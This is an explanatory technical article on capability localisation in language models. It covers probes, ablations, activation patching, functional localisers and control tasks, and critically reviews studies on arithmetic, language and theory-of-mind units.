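# Locating learned capabilities in neural networks with probes, markers and tagged components

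## What it means to say where a capability is

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the training examples. Developers design the training process, but not the mechanisms the network learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand these mechanisms. For example, a large language model trained to predict the next piece of a text also learns to add numbers, write code and find rhymes, though no part of the network was designed for any of these skills.

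Capability localisation is the attempt to find which parts of a trained network produce a particular capability. A researcher attaches a marker, which is anything that makes a part's contribution observable, and then claims, for example, that addition depends on five particular components. People who want to remove a dangerous skill without harming the rest of the model, or to watch for its use, rely on such claims. Much of the difficulty is in defining what it means for a capability to be located somewhere in a network.

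### The parts of a transformer

Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, fragments of words, numbers) and keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta that appears in several of the arithmetic studies below. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer ℓ in a form that amounts to

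$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token and the other terms are the outputs of each layer's two blocks. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Because the state is a sum, a researcher can delete or replace one term. The terms from later layers will then change too, since those layers take the altered sum as their input.

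$\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is a sum over attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from one token position to another. Large models have thousands of them. $\mathrm{MLP}_k$, the multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function and projects the result back. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Some neurons respond to something people can identify. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes one in layer 21 that responds when the result of a calculation has 6 as its units digit, and one in layer 17 that responds when the first number has a 0 in the tens place.

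Heads and neurons have weights, which are fixed after training, and activations, which vary with the input. The residual stream has only activations. A direction can also carry a marker, though it doesn't appear in diagrams of the architecture. It is a line in the space of activations along which some property of the input varies. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) computed a direction for "the tens digit of the answer is 5" by averaging the residual stream over sums with that digit and subtracting the average over sums with other tens digits, holding the hundreds digit fixed.

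Researchers turn to directions because single neurons often serve several purposes. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than its activations have dimensions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three will fit if they lie 120 degrees apart. Any axis through the plane, such as a neuron, then picks up at least two of them. With thousands of dimensions and many more properties, the directions can be nearly perpendicular and interfere only a little, while each neuron still responds to many unrelated properties. In large language models this remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which neurons took on several roles even though the network had enough of them to give each property its own. Whatever the cause, a marker on one neuron touches several functions at once, and a skill that looks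 scattered across neurons may be compact along some direction. Attention heads have the same problem, according to Sharkey and colleagues, who conclude that networks do not divide naturally along the lines of their architecture.

### Capabilities, facts and single behaviours

A capability is a skill that a model shows across many inputs, such as addition. Knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia is instead recall of a stored fact, and printing 423 after one particular sum is a single behaviour. Yan tested Llama-3-8B on addition using pairs of numbers from 1 to 999 whose sum lies between 200 and 999. There are nearly half a million such prompts, and the model answered about 99% of the sampled ones correctly. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They reserve the word "capability" for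 behaviour that does not rest solely on factual knowledge or memorisation, and they expect it to need several components working together.

In practice, researchers define a capability by the set of prompts they use to test it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) uses four-token prompts, each consisting of a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign, and keeps only those that the model completes correctly. It then looks for a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components and the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on those prompts. Other researchers trace a circuit for a single prompt, which may tell them a lot about that answer but little about the capability.

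The everyday name of a skill may also cover more than one thing inside the network. *Modular Arithmetic* ranks neurons by how well they separate digit values, once for addition and once for subtraction. In layers 15 to 17, the top 50 neurons for addition and the top 50 for subtraction overlap by 12% to 36% for the units digit and by 2% to 8% for the tens digit. A claim about where "arithmetic" is might therefore be true for addition but not for subtraction.

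### Four claims in one phrase

"The capability is located here" can mean any of the following.

- The information is readable here. A classifier that receives only this component's activations can predict the relevant quantity, such as the sum, on inputs outside its training set.
- The model needs this component. Removing it reliably damages the skill.
- Restoring this component restores the behaviour. A researcher copies its activation from a run that produces the right answer into one that does not, and the right answer appears.
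- Training stored the capability in these weights. The component's own parameters implement the skill, as opposed to passing on signals that other components produced.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) defines versions of the first three separately and splits restoration into two tests. The first removes a component's activation and then puts it back in the same prompt, which shows only that the damage is reversible. The second moves an activation into a different prompt and checks whether the model gives the answer that belongs to the original prompt. This test is harder to pass because the activation has to keep its effect in a new context.

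An experiment on arithmetic shows how much the four can differ. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and trained classifiers on its activations at the last token before the answer. The 800 problems were balanced so that the model got half of them wrong. In the deeper layers, the classifiers recovered the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy. A classifier that only tracked what the model was about to print would have been right about half the time. So the correct digit was readable from the activations in many cases where the model printed a wrong one.

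Sun and colleagues checked whether the classifiers were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, the classifiers could read the digits of both input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but not the sum. If they could add, they should have been able to read the sum too. Sun and colleagues think the activations probably hold partial, noisy information about the result, which the classifiers clean up but the model's output stage does not.

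Experiments by Bair and colleagues on Llama and Qwen models suggest that a skill can depend on a few attention heads that are not enough to restore it on their own. Setting the output of as few as five heads to zero (an ablation) cut performance on the target skill by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks largely intact. Mathematics was one of the skills affected this way. But when they kept the task-specific heads and ablated most of the others, the models did badly. They describe this second test as preliminary, but it is reason enough not to say that the skill is located in the five heads. They also found "universal" heads, whose removal damages many skills at once. Arithmetic needs these heads too, but it would be odd to call them the location of arithmetic when so many other skills also depend on them.

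Yan's experiments are a clear example of restoration. He took pairs of additions that Llama-3-8B answers correctly, copied the residual stream at the last token from the first problem's run into the second's, and counted a success only if the model then printed the first problem's sum. This never worked up to layer 16 and always worked from layer 17 onwards. Copying every position except the last succeeded about 99% of the time up to layer 16 and almost never afterwards. *All for One* (2025) reports a similar result for mental arithmetic, found by restricting which tokens can exchange information. The last token receives the necessary information in a few middle layers, and the meaningful computation happens at that token in late layers.

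The result locates the point at which the answer, or everything required to finish it, has reached the last position. It doesn't show that the ability to add is in layer 17, because the copied vector contains no weights and includes everything the earlier layers computed. Zeroing all attention from layer 18 to the end left accuracy at 99.9% or better, which is consistent with this location. The paper is inconsistent about layer 17's own attention. The text describes it as dispensable, but the table shows accuracy near zero when it is zeroed too. The table fits the copying experiment better, since the answer is absent from the last position after layer 16 and present after layer 17, and only attention can move it between positions.

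In principle, a component can restore a correct answer without being necessary for it. Suppose two heads each deliver the same digit to the last position. Copying either head's activation from a working run into a failing one could correct the answer, but removing either head from a working run would change nothing, because the other would still deliver the digit.

Claims that a component stores a capability have the least evidence behind them. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a component can look decisive in activation experiments when it only gathers or amplifies signals from upstream. The study therefore takes a base model and a further-trained version with the same architecture, copies the weights of one head or neuron from the further-trained version into the base model, and measures how far an internal state associated with the behaviour recovers. The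 best candidates for storage were in shallow layers, while heads in the middle layers mostly gathered and routed signals. The study concerned instruction following, and its results depend on the pair of models it compared.

The evidence for where arithmetic is stored is weaker. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares circuits before and after further training on addition and subtraction, and reports that the shallow layers barely change. This helps locate the changes made by further training, but leaves open where the original training put the skill. Every addition may still have to pass through a layer that further training leaves alone. Claims about storage also differ from the other claims because they hold even when the model isn't using the skill. While a model is writing a poem, its activations contain no sum to read or restore, but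 the ability to add is still stored in its weights.

### What a complete claim specifies

A survey of knowledge localisation, posted as a preprint in August 2026, attributes much of the disagreement in this literature to underspecified claims. Its checklist says that a localisation claim should state the notion of location, the units, the system of representation (such as the network's own neurons or a set of learned directions) and the measurement procedure. The claim should also specify the target skill, the inputs that define it, and a budget for how many heads, dimensions or layers the location can include.

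Its three notions match the four claims above only roughly. "Representational" corresponds to readable, and "causal" covers both need and restoration. "Editable" means that changing these weights can alter the knowledge. This is a weaker claim than storage, because a researcher may be able to block a skill at a place that never held it.

By the checklist, Yan's copying result is a restoration claim about the entire residual stream at one token position and one layer, in the model's own coordinates. Yan copied between pairs of prompts that the model already answered correctly, and the target was addition with three-digit results in a single wording. The wording matters because when Yan learned digit directions from one wording and used them to edit answers under three paraphrases, two paraphrases gave nearly the same success and the third did markedly worse.

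### Three kinds of marker

The procedure entry on the checklist is mainly the choice of marker, and markers differ in what they do to the model. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, like those that recovered the correct digit in Gemma. It reads the activations without changing the model's weights or answers, so the doubt is whether the model uses the information the probe picks up. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), one reason for doubt is that many different probes can reach the same accuracy on the same activations while relying on different directions, and accuracy alone cannot show which of those directions, if any, the model relies on.

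An intervention, such as ablating a component or copying activations, changes the computation during one forward pass (a single run from input to output) without changing the weights. Unlike probes, interventions give evidence about cause, but they do so by putting the network into a state it may never reach on its own. Later layers receive a sum with one term removed or replaced, and other components may compensate for the loss. It is therefore unclear whether the disturbed network shows how the undisturbed one works.

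A tag acts earlier, on training itself. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and steering components, distinguishes changes to activations at run time from optimisation that permanently updates a chosen subset of weights while the rest stay frozen or learn more slowly. A tag also controls which weights are updated, but does so to decide in advance where a capability will go. Gradient routing, for example, lets chosen training data update only chosen weights. The researcher then has to check whether the capability developed in the intended location and whether it also developed elsewhere. Because the tag helped to shape the network, the researcher also has to ask whether ordinary training would have produced the same capability.

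## Defining the capability and marking the units that respond to it

A marker picks up everything the prompts defining a capability have in common, which always includes features other than the skill, such as wording, length and the form of the answer.

### From a skill to a set of prompts

A dataset for addition might consist of a thousand prompts such as "132 + 129 =". A component that matters for all of them could be adding, reading digits or reacting to the equals sign. Spelling the same sums out in words gives a second dataset that requires addition without digits or an equals sign. Unrelated tasks, such as grammar questions, show whether disturbing the component harms addition in particular or the model in general. Among a hundred thousand candidate components, some will fit any batch of prompts by luck, so the researcher also has to set some prompts aside before the search begins and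 use them to identify these chance matches.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) and ran them on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Most of the arithmetic appears twice, in symbols and in words. Every item is a minimal pair, meaning two prompts that differ only in a detail that changes the right answer, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". For each MLP neuron, they multiplied the difference in activation between the two prompts by a gradient, which estimates how strongly the neuron affects the answer. A neuron that reacts only to the equals sign has the same activation in both prompts, so it scores zero.

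Researchers marked the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons marked for both, divided by the number marked for either. Tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, and tasks in different domains by 3.0%. The researchers then disturbed the neurons marked for one task while the model worked on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

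The contrast is large, but its size depends on the cutoff and on how the marked neurons are disturbed. At a cutoff of 0.1%, overlap within domains is more than four times the overlap across them, but at 5% it is only 1.4 times. Han and colleagues replaced each marked neuron's activation with its value on the other prompt of the pair, which pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered the formal reasoning score by 32.9 points, while setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by 6.2. That was still far more than the 0.7-point drop in the other domains.

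### When tasks share a format instead of a skill

Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks in that study use the same template. The prompt gives two short scenes, each with a label such as "absorbs" or "reflects", and then a third scene for the model to label. A neuron that helps the model choose between labels already in the prompt would count as a physical reasoning neuron in all seven tasks. Minimal pairs don't filter out such a neuron, because the choice of label changes between the two prompts in each pair.

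Han and colleagues point out that GPT-2, an older model that can't do the reasoning tasks, shows only a split between language and everything else. This is evidence against shared vocabulary as the explanation, since GPT-2 also represents the meanings of the words. It is weaker evidence against a shared format, because a model that fails the tasks may also fail to use the template. Three of the social tasks have the same two-example layout, so comparing them with the seven physical tasks would help separate the effect of format from that of subject.

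Training the neurons marked for one dataset can raise a model's score on an unrelated one. In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) marked neurons in Llama-2-7B for one dataset, trained only those neurons on it, and tested the model on other datasets. Training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, raised the maths score from 0 to 25, and training on Emotion, a set of texts labelled with feelings, raised it to 24. In GPT-J, a model of similar size, the gains were 27 and 25 points.

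Labelling feelings is unlikely to have taught the models arithmetic. The simplest explanation is that the original model didn't answer in the expected form and that training on either dataset taught it to. Huang and colleagues list answering multiple-choice questions among the skills that both datasets require. They don't give the number of options, but guessing among four would score 25%. When they trained enough randomly chosen neurons, the model also reached 24% after five passes through the data. Attention heads can be tied to the multiple-choice format in a similar way. A second dataset is therefore most useful when it changes the form of the answer as well as the wording, for instance by having the model write out a number instead of picking a letter.

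### The functional localiser

Neuroscientists use a standard method, called a functional localiser, to find the parts of a brain that respond to a skill. For language, a volunteer in a scanner reads sentences, then strings of made-up words, and the researchers pick out the regions that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models in *The LLM Language Network*.

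The researcher runs two sets of inputs through the model, a target set that calls on the skill and a control set that resembles it but doesn't. For every unit $i$, the score is Welch's t-statistic:

$$t_i = \frac{\bar a_{i,T} - \bar a_{i,C}}{\sqrt{s_{i,T}^2/n_T + s_{i,C}^2/n_C}}$$

Here $\bar a_{i,T}$ and $\bar a_{i,C}$ are the unit's mean activations on the target and control inputs, $s^2$ is the variance within each set, and $n$ is the number of inputs. Dividing by the spread favours units that respond consistently. With four inputs of each kind, two units might behave as follows.

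| | Target activations | Control activations | Difference in means | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 3.46 |
| Unit B | 0, 2, 8, 10 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 1.18 |

Unit B has the larger difference, but unit A ranks higher because its two sets of responses barely overlap.

The researcher then marks the highest-scoring units (usually the top 1% or less), sets their activations to zero, and measures what the model loses. Zeroing any units might do some damage, so the researcher repeats the test with the same number of randomly chosen units.

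AlKhamissi and colleagues define a unit as one entry of the residual stream after one layer. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries after each of its 32 layers, or 131,072 units, so the top 1% is about 1,300 units. The ranking only identifies candidates, because a top 1% exists for any contrast, even a meaningless one, and even in a network with random weights. If no unit in Llama-3-8B responded to the contrast, about 6,500 would pass a significance test at the 5% level by chance.

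The random control units match the marked units in number but are spread over the whole network, whereas marked units often cluster in certain layers. The two groups may also differ in typical activation size. Drawing the random units from the same layers as the marked ones, with similar typical activations, would make the comparison stricter.

### A language network

To locate language units, AlKhamissi and colleagues used 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, the same materials that neuroscientists use. They tested ten models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding. Zeroing the language units, 0.125% of the total or about 160 in a model the size of Llama-3-8B, lowered scores with a Cohen's d of 0.8 (the difference between two means in units of standard deviation). Zeroing random units gave a d of 0.1, averaged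 over three draws. When 1% of units were zeroed as language units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". It still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing random units.

The marked units also responded to new inputs much as the language areas of the brain do. They responded most strongly to real sentences and less strongly to scrambled words and to grammatical sentences made of invented words. They also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to natural language.

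These results support the claim that the models need the units for language, but they don't show that the units serve only language. People with damage only to the brain's language areas can often still calculate, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails any task given in words.

Han and colleagues found a much cleaner separation. Disturbing their language neurons lowered scores by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in the other domains. The contrast used to select the units probably explains part of the difference. Comparing sentences with non-words marks whatever the model uses to read text, while comparing "the key" with "the keys" marks what it uses to get grammatical number right. The units also differ, and zeroing an entry of the residual stream has a broader effect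 than silencing one MLP neuron because it removes everything that earlier layers wrote there.

### Arithmetic and other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues had less success with two other localisers from neuroscience. The first, which contrasts hard sums with easy ones, picked out units with the expected effect in three of ten models. The second targets theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. It contrasts ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map, and it picked out units with the expected effect in four of the ten models.

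The arithmetic contrast compared hard sums, which used numbers from 100 to 200, with easy sums, which used numbers from 1 to 20. A unit that takes part equally in every addition therefore scores near zero, while one that responds to three-digit numbers may score highly. The localiser was originally meant to find brain regions that work harder on harder problems. It suits that purpose but is a poor way to find units involved in addition, and more data wouldn't fix this.

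Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested both localisers on 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. They zeroed the 1% of units that responded most, the 1% that responded least, and 15 random sets per model. Zeroing the most responsive units did not do significantly more harm than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On a set of competition maths problems, zeroing the least responsive units did the most harm. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, zeroing the units marked by the arithmetic localiser did more harm than zeroing those marked by the theory-of-mind localiser. In this study, being marked by a localiser did not show that units were needed for a skill or specific to it.

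Jamaa and colleagues suspected that the stimuli were too few and too narrow. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *On Emergent Social World Models*, which tests whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatics, the ability to grasp what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Starting from materials that had worked in brain scans, they had GPT-5 write 1,400 new items in four suites, which cover false beliefs and desires, beliefs in economic games, moral responsibility, and the intent behind an utterance. In the games suite, the target and control questions share a story. For example, a glitch turns Nora's fair offer into one euro and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he ends up with.

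Where a suite had several kinds of target and control, they also tried a stricter score, which keeps the lowest t-value over all pairings of a target set $T_j$ with a control set $C_k$:

$$m_i = \min_{j,k}\; t_i(T_j, C_k)$$

A unit then has to respond more to every kind of target than to every kind of control. Combining suites and scores gave eight localisers. In 20 models, they used each localiser to mark the units with a significant response, up to 1% of all units, and zeroed them. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of the least responsive units, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues used random units. The table gives the results over all models and localisers.

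| Difference in accuracy | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind, intact model minus marked units zeroed | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Theory of mind, control units zeroed minus marked units zeroed | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Pragmatics, intact model minus marked units zeroed | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Pragmatics, control units zeroed minus marked units zeroed | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| General language, intact model minus marked units zeroed | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
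| Drop in pragmatics minus drop in general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

The estimates come from a beta regression, which normally works on a log-odds scale, so 0.25 doesn't mean 25 percentage points. For a model that scores 60%, it would mean a fall of about 6 points. Comparing the first two rows is more informative. Zeroing the least responsive units already produced a drop of about 0.19, so roughly three quarters of the damage to theory of mind had nothing to do with the marking. The remaining effect is reliably above zero, but small.

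The evidence that the marked units are specific to theory of mind is even weaker. The fifth row shows no clear loss of general language ability, but its interval is wide enough to include a loss as large as the one for theory of mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that zeroing the marked units hurt entity tracking (following which object is where) about as much as it hurt theory of mind. False-belief stories are usually about objects that someone has moved, so some of these units may only track objects.

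Results varied a good deal with the localiser, and only the false-belief and games suites marked units that did more harm than the control. The suite on the intent behind utterances did not, although it looks closest to pragmatics, and Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling. The task format may matter, since this suite had the model classify an utterance as literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless, whereas the others had it complete a sentence. The units marked by this suite were concentrated in the last layers, where they could be involved in producing those labels, though nobody has tested this.

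Tsvilodub and colleagues tested each localiser ten times, each time marking units on 90% of the items and checking their response on the other 10%. The units marked with the moral suite passed at least nine of the ten tests, which was among the best results. But zeroing them did no more harm than zeroing the control units, so a reliable response to new items doesn't show that the model needs a unit.

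### Neurons shared across examples

Huang and colleagues look for neurons that consistently matter across examples of the same skill, without using a control set. They argue that this approach can localise capabilities but not individual facts.

The paper argues against locating individual facts by testing three earlier methods, which place a fact in a handful of neurons, a layer or a circuit. It compares the locations each method gave in GPT-J for 1,000 facts, each worded five ways. Different wordings of the same fact shared 37.3% of neurons, 32.7% of layers and 7.2% of circuits, though the paper's introduction gives different figures. Zeroing the neurons found for a fact lowered the probability of the right answer in 72.4% of cases, compared with 82.6% for random neurons.

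This is good evidence that the three methods are unreliable, but it doesn't show that facts have no location. The first method picks about 15 neurons per fact out of hundreds of thousands. Two random sets of that size would almost never share a neuron, so 37% agreement means that something about the fact or its phrasing carries over between wordings. Determining which would require measuring the overlap between prompts about different facts.

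The case for capabilities begins with what Huang and colleagues call a decoupling experiment. They wrote 1,000 pairs of prompts in which both prompts contain the same sum, such as 1+1, but one calls for the answer and the other for Python code. To score a neuron, they raised its activation in steps from zero to its actual value and added up the effect on the probability of the correct output. The high-scoring neurons for the two prompts in a pair coincided at a rate of 15.6%. The rate was 7.3% across the prompts that called for an answer and 8.6% across those that called for code. Huang and colleagues concluded that it might be possible to locate what a set of examples has in common, even though single items cannot be located.

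The published figures aren't enough to test the paper's conclusion because they aren't comparable. Keeping the sum and changing the task preserved more neurons than keeping the task and changing the sum, which seems to contradict the conclusion. However, the 15.6% is an average over pairs of prompts, while the other two figures, by the paper's formula, count only neurons that appear for all 1,000 prompts. If a neuron had a 99% chance of appearing for each prompt, independently of the others, its chance of appearing for all 1,000 would be about 0.004%. Two prompts with the same task might therefore share far more than 15.6% of their neurons, which would support the paper's conclusion.

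The formula also divides by the total number of neurons in the network instead of the size of the sets. If the calculation followed this formula, two unrelated sets that each held 40% of the neurons would overlap by 16% by chance. A fair version of the experiment would use pairs of prompts throughout and include pairs with a different sum and a different task, to show how much overlap to expect between any two prompts.

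Huang and colleagues found what they call commonality neurons by averaging a similar score over a whole dataset and marking the neurons with extreme averages, which made up between 0.08% and 0.28% of the total. They did this separately for two halves of each dataset, and the two sets of neurons overlapped by 84% to 98%, depending on the model and dataset. Huang and colleagues contrast the 96.4% overlap for GSM8K with the 37.3% for single facts. The comparison is uneven because each half contained hundreds of examples, so the peculiarities of single prompts averaged out, whereas each location for a fact came from one prompt. Their appendix shows that the overlap rises as they add examples. The equivalent test for a fact would average over hundreds of rewordings.

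Agreement between two halves of a dataset shows that the marking is repeatable, but not what the neurons do, since both halves have the same style and answer format. Overlap between datasets is more informative. In Llama-2-7B, the neurons for GSM8K and MetaMath, a second maths dataset, overlap by 92%, but many MetaMath questions are rewritten from GSM8K. Emotion and IMDB, a set of film reviews, both test sentiment and come from separate sources. Their neurons overlap by 43%, about as much as those for GSM8K and IMDB (42%). Only the code dataset has low overlap with all the others, at 13% to 15%.

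Zeroing the marked neurons in Llama-2-13B lowered accuracy on Emotion from 32% to 5%, while zeroing random neurons left it at 34%. The damage was not specific to one task, though. In the 7B model, zeroing the maths neurons lowered accuracy by 16 points on Emotion and 37 on film reviews, and zeroing the Emotion neurons lowered it by 14 and 36. The effect of zeroing the Emotion neurons on maths could not be measured because the model already scored zero on maths.

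## Fitting a probe and reading the result

A functional localiser scores units one at a time, so it can miss a property that is spread weakly across many units. A probe can detect such a property because it combines all the activations at one point in the network.

### The procedure

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used probes to predict, before a model had written any code, whether it would solve a programming problem. The study ran Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 444 problems with automatic tests. Most probing studies follow roughly the same steps.

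1. Run the model on each prompt and save the activations at a fixed layer and token position. Di Cicco saved the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, which gave 2,560 numbers per problem.
2. Label each prompt. Here the label was whether the model's first attempt passed the tests, which it did for 40% of the problems.
3. Fit a logistic regression to most of the data (80% in this case).
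4. Test it on the rest. Di Cicco did this for 50 random splits and averaged the results.
5. Repeat for other layers and plot the score against depth. This plot is the layer profile.

For an activation vector $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$, the logistic regression gives the probability of a positive label as

$$p(y=1 \mid h_\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_\ell + b)}}$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The vector $w$ is a direction, and the prediction depends only on how far the activation lies along it. A fitted probe therefore also supplies a direction that a researcher can test later.

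The token position matters as much as the layer. In Yan's additions, the answer did not reach the last token until layer 17, so a probe on that token at layer 10 would probably have missed it.

A probe must be tested on held-out data because, with 2,560 numbers per problem and only 355 training problems, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones. Di Cicco limited this overfitting by compressing the activations and penalising large weights, and he chose the penalty's strength using only the training problems.

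Accuracy would also have been misleading, because always predicting failure is right for 60% of the problems. Di Cicco instead reports the AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. His probe's AUC was 0.881.

### What high and low scores mean

A high probe score on held-out data shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label. The model may not use that information. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. Researchers test separately whether the model uses it, for example by removing the probe's direction from the activations.

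A high score also doesn't establish what information the probe is using. Longer programming problems tend to be harder, and a classifier given only the length of the prompt scored 0.657. Di Cicco therefore estimated how each of the 2,560 numbers varied with length, subtracted that part and refitted the probe. The score fell only to 0.842, so length explains little of the result. But Di Cicco did not control for difficulty, so the probe could still be measuring how hard the problem is more than Qwen's ability.

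One way to check what a probe has picked up is to train the same probe on a different model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used this control for probes that predict when a 70-billion-parameter model will give a certain kind of response. The probes reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.866. An identical probe reached 0.72 on a one-billion-parameter model that never gave such responses, so much of what the first probe picked up must have been a property of the prompts. Another control, which needs less computation, is a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt. In one of its tests, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if it beats such a classifier by at least 10 percentage points.

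A low score is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong label. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes identified black and white pieces with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The players alternate, so a black piece is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. To recover its colour, a probe has to combine whose piece it is with whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot do this in the way required.

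Information can also be present in a form a linear probe cannot read. The same survey lists models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its final linear step with an MLP. The model answered about 95% of problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations managed about 20%, compared with about 1% by chance. Ordinary language models keep the linear final step, and Saurez and colleagues argue that whatever a linear step reads must lie along directions that stay the same across contexts. Their argument doesn't cover information the model reads nonlinearly, so a failed linear probe in the middle of a network is weak evidence that the information is absent.

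### Linear and flexible probes

When a linear probe fails, a researcher can try a more flexible one, usually an MLP with one or two hidden layers, but that probe may compute the answer itself. Sun and colleagues could read both input numbers in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B. Given enough examples, an MLP could learn to add those numbers, and it would then output the sum at a layer where the model has not yet computed it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

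Some recent studies fit both linear and MLP probes and compare them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) did this at all 42 layers of a model. On one task both probes reached about 80%, which suggests that the information was already in a linear form. On a task with three classes, the MLP did about 7 points better. That gap alone cannot show whether the model stores the information in a nonlinear form or the MLP computes part of the answer itself.

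### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to assign each word in a set of news articles one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help in predicting these tags. The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The selectivity of a probe is then

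$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The table compares a linear probe with an MLP that has one hidden layer, first at full size and then with a 10-dimensional bottleneck.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
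| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large MLP does nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Its low selectivity shows that it could have learned which tag each word usually takes, though not that it did. The smaller MLP is almost as accurate on the real task, which suggests that most of the large one's capacity was unnecessary.

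Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input. The probe may therefore have relied more on word identity there and less on any representation of grammar.

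The most selective probe isn't always the best choice. On a second task, identifying which other word each word in a sentence depends on, an MLP with two hidden layers was more accurate than the simplest probe (92.8% against 91.0%), even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned both for selectivity. Some information about sentence structure may be in a form that the simplest probe can't extract.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that success on the control task comes entirely from the probe. Its own probing method scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The random tags depend on which word is present, and the activations carry that information. A high control score can therefore reflect how easily words can be identified from the activations, as well as how much the probe can memorise.

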